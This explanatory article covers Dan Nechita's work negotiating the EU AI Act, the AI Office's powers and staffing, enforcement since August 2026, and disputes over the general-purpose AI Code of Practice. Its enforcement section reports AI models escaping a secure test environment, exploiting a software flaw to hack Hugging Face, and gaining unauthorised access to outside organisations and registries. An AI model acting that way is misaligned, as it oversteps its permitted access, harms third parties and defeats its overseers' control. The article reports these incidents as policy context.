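# Dan Nechita on putting the EU AI Act into practice: the AI Office, the Code of Practice and the deadlines

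## Who Dan Nechita is and what he has said on the record

Dan Nechita is a policy adviser who helped lead the technical negotiations on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act for the European Parliament. He was head of cabinet, or chief of staff, to Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament (MEP) and one of the two lawmakers who steered the Act through Parliament. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers AI systems that companies and public bodies sell or use in the European Union and has separate rules for the large models on which many of those systems run. In 2024, after the negotiators had settled the text, Nechita gave several interviews about what the law requires and how the EU should carry it out.

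### Career

IAPP's *Dan-Flaviu Nechita*, a speaker biography from a professional association for privacy specialists, says Nechita "(co-) led" the technical negotiations on the AI Act. Informa Connect's *Dan Nechita*, a listing for a risk-management conference, calls him "the lead technical negotiator". The more modest wording fits the way Parliament organised the work, because two committees shared the file, as Nechita explained in Transcend's *5 takeaways on shaping the EU AI Act with Dan Nechita* (2024), an interview write-up from a privacy-software company. Each committee had its own rapporteur, the MEP who leads on a law, and another 12 "shadow" rapporteurs followed it for other political groups. Nechita put the total at about 40 MEPs, including those from other committees with a say in parts of the text.

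His earlier jobs were mostly in security policy and digital government. He was a State Counselor to Romanian prime minister Dacian Cioloș, responsible for e-governance, digitalisation and cybersecurity, and worked on the Global Zero nuclear disarmament initiative at the World Security Institute. The AI Act was only part of his job during the 2019–2024 Parliament. He also oversaw committee work on civil liberties, foreign affairs and defence, and on relations with the United States, according to Lexxion's *Dan F. Nechita*, a biography from those years.

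Nechita then became EU Director of the Transatlantic Policy Network (TPN), which dates from 1991 and promotes cooperation between the EU and the United States. Its participants include politicians from both sides, corporate leaders, think tanks, civil society groups and academics, according to TPN's *Now available — Transatlantic Week 2026 Report* (2026). Tudorache joined the cabinet of the European commissioner Stéphane Séjourné in 2024, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. Tudorache's statements are not evidence of Nechita's views, although the two worked closely on the Act and may well agree about most of it.

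### How the EU made the law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each amend the proposal, and both must approve the same text before it becomes law. They usually reach that text in trilogues, closed negotiations in which the Commission also takes part. Politicians lead the trilogues and decide the contested points. Between those meetings, their staff, the technical negotiators, go through the draft line by line, agree on wording where there is no political dispute, and prepare possible compromises where there is one. A technical negotiator knows in detail why a clause reads as it does but has no vote on it, and their later account of its purpose has no legal force of its own.

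The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament followed in June 2023, as *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) recounts. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and Parliament's text included new duties for providers of foundation models, then the term for large models that serve many purposes. Parliament's two lead committees had added these duties in May 2023. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

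Those duties nearly kept the law from passing. On the eve of the fifth trilogue, in October 2023, Tudorache named three remaining obstacles in an interview with Fleming-Jones (2023), in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*: foundation models, governance, and the Council's wish for law enforcement exemptions from the Act's bans. The following month, France and Germany pushed to withdraw the planned approach to foundation models, and Parliament's side reportedly ended a meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who walked out. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Zenner recalled thinking then that the law had at most a 10% chance of passing. The negotiators nevertheless reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023, and Parliament approved the final text in March 2024.

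### The basic concepts of the AI Act

The Commission adapted much of its proposal from EU product safety law, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains. Under such law, a manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. Parliament then pressed for stronger protection of fundamental rights, against resistance from the Commission, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). In the resulting law, the duties depend mainly on what an AI system is for.

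The Act bans some uses outright, such as "social scoring", which means rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The next tier down is high-risk systems. Some of these are safety parts of products that already need outside checks, such as medical devices. Others work in sensitive areas listed in the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. A system in one of these listed areas can be exempt from the high-risk tier if it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not profile people. According to Digital Watch's *Unpacking the EU AI Act*, high-risk systems must meet requirements on data governance, transparency, human oversight, robustness and accuracy, and must pass a conformity assessment before they reach the market. Systems in a lighter tier only have to meet disclosure rules, such as making sure people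 know they are talking to a chatbot. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no new obligations.

Duties also depend on a company's role. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. If a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, it is the provider and the employer who uses the tool is the deployer. The provider has to meet most of the high-risk requirements. The employer has to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool and monitor how it performs. But an employer who substantially modifies a high-risk tool, or resells it under their own brand, takes over the provider's duties.

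This scheme works poorly for a large language model, which has no single purpose. The same model can draft advertisements, screen job applicants or answer medical questions, and its developer may not know which. The final Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The law distinguishes models from systems, so a chatbot is a system and the language model inside it is a general-purpose model. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gives GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and Mistral as examples of models under these rules.

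In a November 2024 interview with DataCamp, an online school for data and AI skills, Nechita described the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models as two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm tied to the most capable models, must also evaluate those models, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

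Article 53 of the Act requires providers to give the documentation to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the authorities. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but the copyright duties still apply. Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models, including a general duty to assess and mitigate the risks.

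The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the commissioner in charge of digital policy, sets out two ways a model can enter the upper tier. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), the model counts as having systemic risk unless the provider can show otherwise. The Commission can also decide that a model belongs in this tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, so a model below the threshold can still face the stricter duties. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office, a new body within the Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

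### The public record of his views

Almost all of Nechita's known public statements on the Act are from 2024. The earliest with a firm date is PrivacyPod's *In the room where the AI Act happened with Dan Nechita* (2024), a podcast episode from 3 February, before the final votes. According to its description, he talked about the all-night negotiations in December, the leak of the text and what had happened to the rules on general-purpose AI. He also discussed the Act's approval and final text with the technology lawyer Giulio Coraggio in Diritto al Digitale's *The Exciting Moments of Final Approval of the AI Act*, an undated episode that seems to be from the same period. Neither podcast offers a written transcript, and the episode descriptions don't give enough detail to support any claim about his position on the subjects discussed.

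The next interview is better documented. Ron De Jesus, Transcend's Field Chief Privacy Officer, spoke to Nechita in Brussels, and the company released the video on 9 July 2024 as Transcend's *Field Trips Episode 1, with Dan Nechita* (2024). The write-up followed a week later. It quotes Nechita directly, but De Jesus chose the quotations for an audience of privacy officers, and most are only a sentence or two long.

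Nechita recalled that defining artificial intelligence for the Act had been "very, very hard" and had come close to deadlock. Lawmakers resolved this by working in parallel with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that was revising its own definition, so that the two would converge. Both definitions now depend on whether a machine-based system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A shared definition makes it easier for companies outside Europe to work out which products each country's rules cover.

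The second remark was about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data-protection law, which Nechita called a "golden standard" from which the negotiators had started. Both laws require impact assessments. The GDPR requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data in advance, and the AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Nechita thought privacy officers were a natural choice to handle compliance with the AI Act, but cautioned that they had a lot to learn because it has more requirements than data protection did. In the same conversation, Nechita took joint credit with Tudorache for the idea of the AI Office.

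The fullest source is the DataCamp interview, published on 28 November 2024. The parliamentary term had ended by then, and Nechita was speaking as a former negotiator about a law that others had to carry out. DataCamp published a complete transcript, but it appears to be automatically generated, so it is more reliable for the substance of his answers than for their exact wording.

Nechita's other appearances add little to the record. He moderated two IAPP panels on enforcement in 2024, and Informa Connect lists two talks, one of them a review of "a year in elections", which suggests 2024 as well. He has stayed close to the subject since then, but as a moderator. The Transatlantic Policy Network's *TPN Spring Update 2025* (2025) lists him as moderator of a lunch for congressional staff in Washington in January 2025. At the network's conference that July, he again moderated the session for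 political staff, while someone else chaired the panel on AI, according to its *TPN Update Special Edition Transatlantic Week 2025* (2025). The network's *2026 Events* (2026) lists two events closer to the topic, both moderated by Nechita: a roundtable on AI governance, including military uses, with the US senator Gary Peters on 5 May, and one on technology regulation with a Qualcomm executive on 15 June. The network published none of his remarks from either event.

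The European Commission received the final Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for model providers, on 10 July 2025, according to its announcement *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). No public statement by Nechita on the finished Code has come to light, which is not evidence of either approval or disappointment.

### His case for the law: trust and adoption

In the DataCamp interview, Nechita defended the AI Act by arguing that rules make AI systems safer, that safer systems earn people's trust, and that people who trust AI are more willing to adopt it. If he is right, regulation can help the European AI market grow. His argument also connects limiting risks with supporting innovation, two official aims that might seem to conflict. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) list both among the Act's purposes in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing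 from Parliament's research service.

The reasoning is most plausible where buyers cannot judge a product for themselves. A hospital that wants software to help read scans has no practical way to check how the developer trained and tested it. If the law requires the developer to test the software, document its limits and answer for failures, the hospital has a reason beyond the sales pitch to rely on it. The rules for medicines and aircraft work in much the same way.

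The obvious difficulty with Nechita's argument is that expensive compliance could raise prices or keep smaller providers out of the market, so that adoption falls even as trust rises. The PrivacyPod hosts asked whether legislators understood how expensive compliance would be. France and Germany had made a related complaint in November 2023, arguing that rules on foundation models would hurt European companies such as the French startup Mistral. They were worried about the companies that build AI, whereas Nechita's argument is about the customers who use it. Both could be right, because European hospitals and employers might adopt more AI while European developers build less of it.

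The link between safety and trust is also weaker than it looks, because customers cannot see whether a model is safe or whether its developer complies with the law. A legal duty to test a model reassures buyers only if they believe that someone competent checks whether the developer has done it. The AI Office is responsible for checking this for general-purpose models.

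## The European AI Office: what he wanted and what was built

Nechita claims part of the credit for the AI Office, which has to do this checking. In July 2024 he told Transcend that the office "wasn't a given" and that Parliament had added it to the law after "an uphill battle". He said the idea came from him and Tudorache "really wanting a body that actually does EU-wide supervision of AI".

### Where the Office came from

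The drafts of the law support most of that account. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no AI Office. It left enforcement to national authorities and created a European Artificial Intelligence Board, where those authorities would meet to coordinate and give advice. The Council kept this arrangement in its position of December 2022. Parliament's position of June 2023 replaced the Board with a European AI Office, an independent EU body with its own legal personality.

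Parliament's version of the Office would have monitored foundation models, held regular talks with their developers and coordinated cross-border investigations, but national authorities would still have imposed the penalties. The final Act instead lets the Commission investigate and fine model makers directly. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, called this transfer of enforcement powers to the Commission a key element of the December 2023 deal. The Office is not independent, because it is part of the Commission's digital department, DG Connect. On EU-wide supervision, the final law gave Nechita more than Parliament had asked for, though mainly for general-purpose models.

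His claim is less exact on two points. Nechita also said that Parliament had added "the whole discussion on generative AI", but the Council's position already contained provisions on general-purpose AI, though it left the detailed requirements for later. Parliament added the duties for foundation models. As for whose idea the Office was, Table.Media (2024), a German news service, reported that Tudorache had argued vehemently during the negotiations for a European-level AI agency or office. That makes him a leading advocate, but it doesn't establish that he and Nechita thought of it first.

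The Commission announced the Office on 24 January 2024, before Parliament and the Council had formally approved the Act. Kroet reports in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* that France objected to the timing.

### Tasks and legal powers

In his 2024 interviews, Nechita described the Office's work largely as a continuing relationship with a few companies. Its staff would stay in contact with the makers of the strongest models, monitor the risks and receive reports of serious incidents. They could also choose to bring a smaller model under the stricter rules.

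Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require a provider to hand over documents and other information. The Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends such a request. Most contact between the Office and providers can therefore stay informal, but a company that stops cooperating can be legally required to answer.

Article 92 also lets the Commission examine a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the independent scientists on the Act's Scientific Panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints about its provider.

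The Office depends on providers for incident reports. The provider of a systemic-risk model must track and document serious incidents and report them to the Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss may not count, even if it reveals a great deal about a model.

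The Commission has discretion over models below the 10^25 threshold because a developer with better methods could build an equally capable model with less computation. An annex to the Act lists other criteria the Commission can use, including the size and quality of the training data, the model's performance on benchmarks and its number of users. A provider must wait at least six months after the decision before asking for a reassessment.

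If the Office finds a problem, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when these powers took effect.

The AI Office and a national authority can split the supervision of a single product. Suppose a Spanish company sells a hiring tool that runs on an American language model. A Spanish authority checks whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements, and the AI Office checks whether the American company meets its duties for the model. If the Spanish authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the Office to get it.

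The division is harder to maintain when one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The original Act already lets the Office supervise such products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus to make the Office solely responsible for most of them, and for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the Omnibus on 7 May 2026. The Commission's official web page for the Office, *European AI Office*, mentions the agreement but lists no new powers, so it doesn't show how much of the proposal survived. The Office's enforcement has so far concentrated on models, which it supervises under the original Act.

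### Staff and leadership

Nechita said that the Office had to be fully functional by August 2025. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, so by then the Office needed people who could explain the rules, receive incident reports and judge what providers sent in. Under the law, however, the Commission could not use its enforcement powers over model makers until 2 August 2026, and providers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until the summer of 2027 to comply.

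In early 2024 the Commission told member states that the AI Office needed about 100 people, 80 from elsewhere and 20 transferred internally, according to minutes that Kroet saw. By May the plan was to have more than 140 when the Office started work on 16 June, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In December 2024, Voss counted only about 85, of whom around 30 were working on the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 in the two units for compliance and safety by the end of 2025, and pointed out that Britain's AI Safety Institute had over 150 staff even though it had no law to enforce.

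The total then rose to more than 125 by the autumn of 2025, and the Office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The European Commission still put the figure at "more than 125" after the Omnibus agreement of May 2026. Hiring may have stalled, or perhaps nobody had updated the number.

These totals overstate the capacity for supervision, because the Office also funds research and promotes the use of AI. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, said in CSIS's *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025) that three or four of the six units work on innovation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the enforcement powers began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026)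 summarised a *New York Times* article of September 2026 that put the AI safety unit at about 40.

Pay is one reason for the slow growth. Transformer found job postings at the Office with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the Act, said the Office's salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector. The Office can also hire only EU citizens, is under pressure to balance nationalities and takes months to hire someone, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Britain's institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, can recruit from nearly all nationalities and pay more than normal civil service rates. It had about 250 staff in August 2025. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute that year.

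The Commission's answers to such complaints have mostly concerned money and the purpose of the Office. When Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked in early 2024 how it would pay for the Office, the Commission replied that it planned to move funds from an existing digital programme and was not counting on extra money in the EU's long-term budget, which runs to 2027. Sioli presented the mix of tasks as deliberate and called innovation policy and trust policy "two sides of the same coin". She argued that people will use AI only if they trust it, which is very close to Nechita's own case for the law. She also suggested that the Code of Practice could save work, because it serves as something like a checklist for companies that sign it, while those that don't will have to answer more questions. None of this addresses the shortage of specialists that Voss complained about.

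The leadership posts took even longer to fill. Petropoulos and Reddel complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that, more than 100 days into its setup, the Office had neither a head of its AI Safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. Both posts were still empty in the autumn of 2025. By then the Office had able researchers, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute, but it had missed Nechita's deadline in an important respect, because its safety unit had no permanent head when the safety duties took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing of models.

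For a time it seemed that Tudorache would run the safety unit. On 13 June 2024, Table.Media relayed a report by the French news service Contexte that he would become its head, responsible for evaluating and testing general-purpose models. His experience was in law and government, as a judge, a Commission official working on migration and a Romanian interior minister. Petropoulos and Reddel did not mention him and were writing about the adviser's post, which they feared the Commission would give to an internal official. But part of their reasoning also applies to the safety unit. They thought scientists and engineers would be reluctant to join an office without a well-qualified leader, and noted that the American AI safety institute had made Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, its head of AI safety.

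The case for appointing Tudorache would have been his knowledge of the law and of how Brussels works, which matters in a unit whose findings can lead to a recall. He did not get the job and instead joined the cabinet of Séjourné, where the European Internet Forum lists him as diplomatic adviser. Neither he nor Nechita has had a known post in the Office.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The enforcement powers began less than two weeks after the disclosure of a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer.

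The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Until then its approach had been very cooperative, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, described the requests in an interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some makers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said some providers got no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. This is much the way of working Nechita had described. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers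 and companies that build on other firms' models.

The Commission's public tone soon hardened. On 11 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for the companies to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

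It is in dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that it does not, because its research exemption covers testing. Article 2 does exclude research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and Sioli had cited this exemption in 2025 as evidence that the Act does not hold back innovation. But the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks includes risks that may stem from a model's development. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although a closed test from which an agent escapes does not obviously count as real-world testing. The Commission's case looks stronger where the model was already on sale, because the exemption applies only before release. If the lawyers' reading prevails, the Office could have little power over a dangerous model until its developer releases it.

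Incident reporting has shown a different weakness. OpenAI told the Office about the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was required to, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Some earlier incidents went unreported. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no incident report. The company said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. It also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had turned into a message board. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly, and the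 law's wording leaves room for that. But the Office cannot monitor risks as Nechita described if it learns of incidents from outside researchers.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. As of early December 2026, all publicly known enforcement steps were requests for information, not fines or recalls.

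That is a reasonable start for powers only four months old, since the Office needs evidence before it can order anything. Critics want it to move faster. Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also objected that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in tests.

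## The Code of Practice and the dispute over what negotiators intended

The AI Office depends on what companies declare partly because the Act sets general duties for model makers and leaves much of the detail open. In the DataCamp interview, Nechita called this arrangement co-regulation, in which the law sets the duties and the AI Office and the companies work out together how to meet them. He did not name the Code of Practice, although experts were already drafting it. The interview came out in November 2024, on the last day for comments on the European Commission's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

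Testing illustrates why lawmakers might want such an arrangement. Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to run adversarial tests, but it doesn't specify how long the testers should have. The Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks. If that proves too short, the Code is much easier to change than the Act.

### How the experts drafted the Code

The Code's legal basis is Article 56, which sets out what Verfassungsblog calls a co-regulatory procedure. The AI Office and the member states' AI Board must ensure that the code covers at least the duties of general-purpose model providers. The Office may invite those providers, civil society groups, academics and others to help draft it. The Office and the Board then judge whether the code is adequate.

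Marcelin and Apraxine explain that the Commission can also give a code general validity across the EU, unless a committee of national experts rejects the plan by a qualified majority. If no adequate code had been ready by August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself, so the companies could influence the rules but not block them.

Independent experts drafted the Code, rather than officials or company staff. The Office chose 13 people without financial interests in the field, five as chairs and eight as vice-chairs. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former MEP. One working group handled transparency and copyright, and three others each handled part of systemic risk. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants could attend working group meetings and comment in writing. An opening consultation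 drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. The process was broader than Nechita's description suggests, since he spoke only of the Office and the companies.

The second draft followed in December 2024 and the third in March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May and about three weeks before the duties took effect. The text also became simpler. In the third draft, the chairs dropped the performance indicators, several of which they considered easy to game, and a requirement to re-evaluate models every six months. That draft had 18 commitments, while the final Code has 12, divided into 40 measures. On 1 August 2025, the Office and the Board published an assessment that found the Code adequate.

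### What signatories promise and gain

Under the Transparency chapter, one of three in the Code, a provider documents its model on a standard form and keeps each version for ten years. Companies that build on the model can ask for more information and should normally get it within 14 days, according to the text that one of the vice-chairs put online (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*). The AI Office receives the part of the form intended for it only on request.

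The Copyright chapter deals mainly with how providers collect training data. Their web crawlers, which copy text from websites, must not bypass paywalls and must obey robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should not visit. Rightsholders object that robots.txt was not designed for this purpose and gives them too few options, but they haven't agreed on a replacement. A provider can follow the whole chapter and still infringe copyright, because the chapter covers only the AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy.

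The Safety and Security chapter makes up most of the Code and applies only to systemic-risk models. Before releasing a model, the provider identifies its systemic risks, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the provider adds safeguards and assesses the model again. This continues until every identified risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them and include a safety margin. They must also send the Office a report on the model before release.

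The chapter is more specific than the Act about incidents. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and two days if it has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so the chapter leaves a signatory such as OpenAI less room to read its reporting duty narrowly. An attempted attack may still fall outside the chapter's wording.

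Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it promises companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways. It also said informally that, for the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories who had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

Some details were still unsettled after the Code came out. Signatories now meet in a taskforce chaired by the Office to agree on how to apply the text, which is close to what Nechita described. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on one commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risks. The report analyses the commitment's wording and gives providers a detailed checklist.

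### Which risks count as systemic

Co-regulation is easiest to defend when the law has settled the political questions and left only technical ones. The Code's third draft, published on 11 March 2025 (CADE, *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), raised the at least partly political question of which risks the makers of the most capable models must assess.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required providers to assess four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents. A second list covered other risks to public safety, fundamental rights and society, including risks to privacy, free expression and democratic processes. Providers had to assess a risk on this list only if it was reasonably foreseeable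 and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* pointed out that discrimination had moved from the mandatory list to the second one.

Later that month, eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Virkkunen that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was suddenly "entirely voluntary" and that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". The signatories included Brando Benifei, who had led the file in Parliament with Tudorache, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council during Spain's presidency. Voss and five other current or former MEPs also signed. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported the letter at the time.

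"Voluntary" was a slight exaggeration, because providers still had to assess a risk on the second list if it met both conditions, though they decided for themselves whether it did. Neither Nechita nor Tudorache is among the signatories, but that doesn't show what either of them thought.

The disagreement comes from Article 3(65) of the Act, which sets several conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

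The negotiators argued that the drafters had confused the test for which models fall under the stricter rules with the test for which risks a provider must assess. In their view, capabilities help determine which models are covered, but once a model is covered, its provider must assess every kind of harm in the definition. They noted that the Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model because of its size and reach, and argued that it would be odd if the provider could then ignore harms that come from that reach. They also cited recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which gives discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy as examples of what can go wrong.

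The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, defended the same reading. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that providers must by law report serious incidents involving breaches of fundamental rights, so they are evidently expected to watch for such harm. CDT also worried about outside testing, because external assessors only had to examine the risks a provider had identified. In a joint letter from civil society groups, CDT (2025) added that providers could refuse to share information about optional risks with companies building on their models.

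The drafters treated "specific" as a condition each risk had to meet. For example, if much weaker models can produce the same hateful text, that risk is not specific to the most advanced ones, however serious it is. In notes to the third draft, they explained that they had narrowed the mandatory list for this reason. They also wrote that some of the risks they had left out would be better dealt with by other parts of the AI Act and by other laws, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act for online platforms and the Digital Markets Act for dominant technology companies.

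The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter repeated their reading in a statement accompanying the final text, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and they asked the Commission to clarify that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

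Their argument about other laws is weaker. CDT replied that most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to systems, and that a product can run on a systemic-risk model without being high-risk itself. Even the provider of a high-risk product only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. If the bias in a Spanish company's hiring tool comes from the American model inside it, the Spanish company may be unable to remove it. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) similarly argued that risks to fundamental rights are linked to how developers train and fine-tune a model. The other laws also have gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires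 no assessment of fundamental rights.

The drafters' argument from the text is stronger. Recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override its definitions, and the negotiators' reading makes the word "specific" nearly redundant. The negotiators' letter quoted the list of harms from the definition but omitted the words about high-impact capabilities that come before it. Their memory of what they agreed is good evidence of political intent, but a court would start from the text they adopted.

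Still, the narrow reading requires evidence about each risk, so it doesn't justify setting aside fundamental rights as a category. Some of that evidence favours the critics. CDT cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against it. At least one form of discrimination may therefore grow as models become more capable.

In the DataCamp interview, before the third draft existed, Nechita said that systemic risk arises as models spread through systems across an economy. A biased model inside thousands of hiring tools would be a clear case. This explanation matches the part of the definition about the value chain and fits well with the negotiators' emphasis on reach. It fits some of the mandatory risks poorly, since one person could use a model to help make a biological weapon even if few businesses had adopted it. The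 two sides disagreed about whether a risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Nechita was giving a general explanation to a broad audience and did not address that question, so neither side can claim his explanation as support.

### How the final Code resolved the dispute

The final Code kept the drafters' legal test but made it compulsory to look for other risks. Signatories must always assess the same four risks. They must also list other risks that could be systemic, drawing on five areas, including fundamental rights, and on examples such as discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. They then analyse the risks on their list and decide which are systemic. To qualify as systemic, a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

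Suppose a provider learns that its model ranks women below equally qualified men. It has to consider discrimination as a possible systemic risk, but it may conclude that older and weaker models do the same and that the risk does not meet the legal test. It must keep track of key decisions like this one and show them to the AI Office on request. Much therefore depends on whether the Office asks to see the decision and accepts the provider's reasoning.

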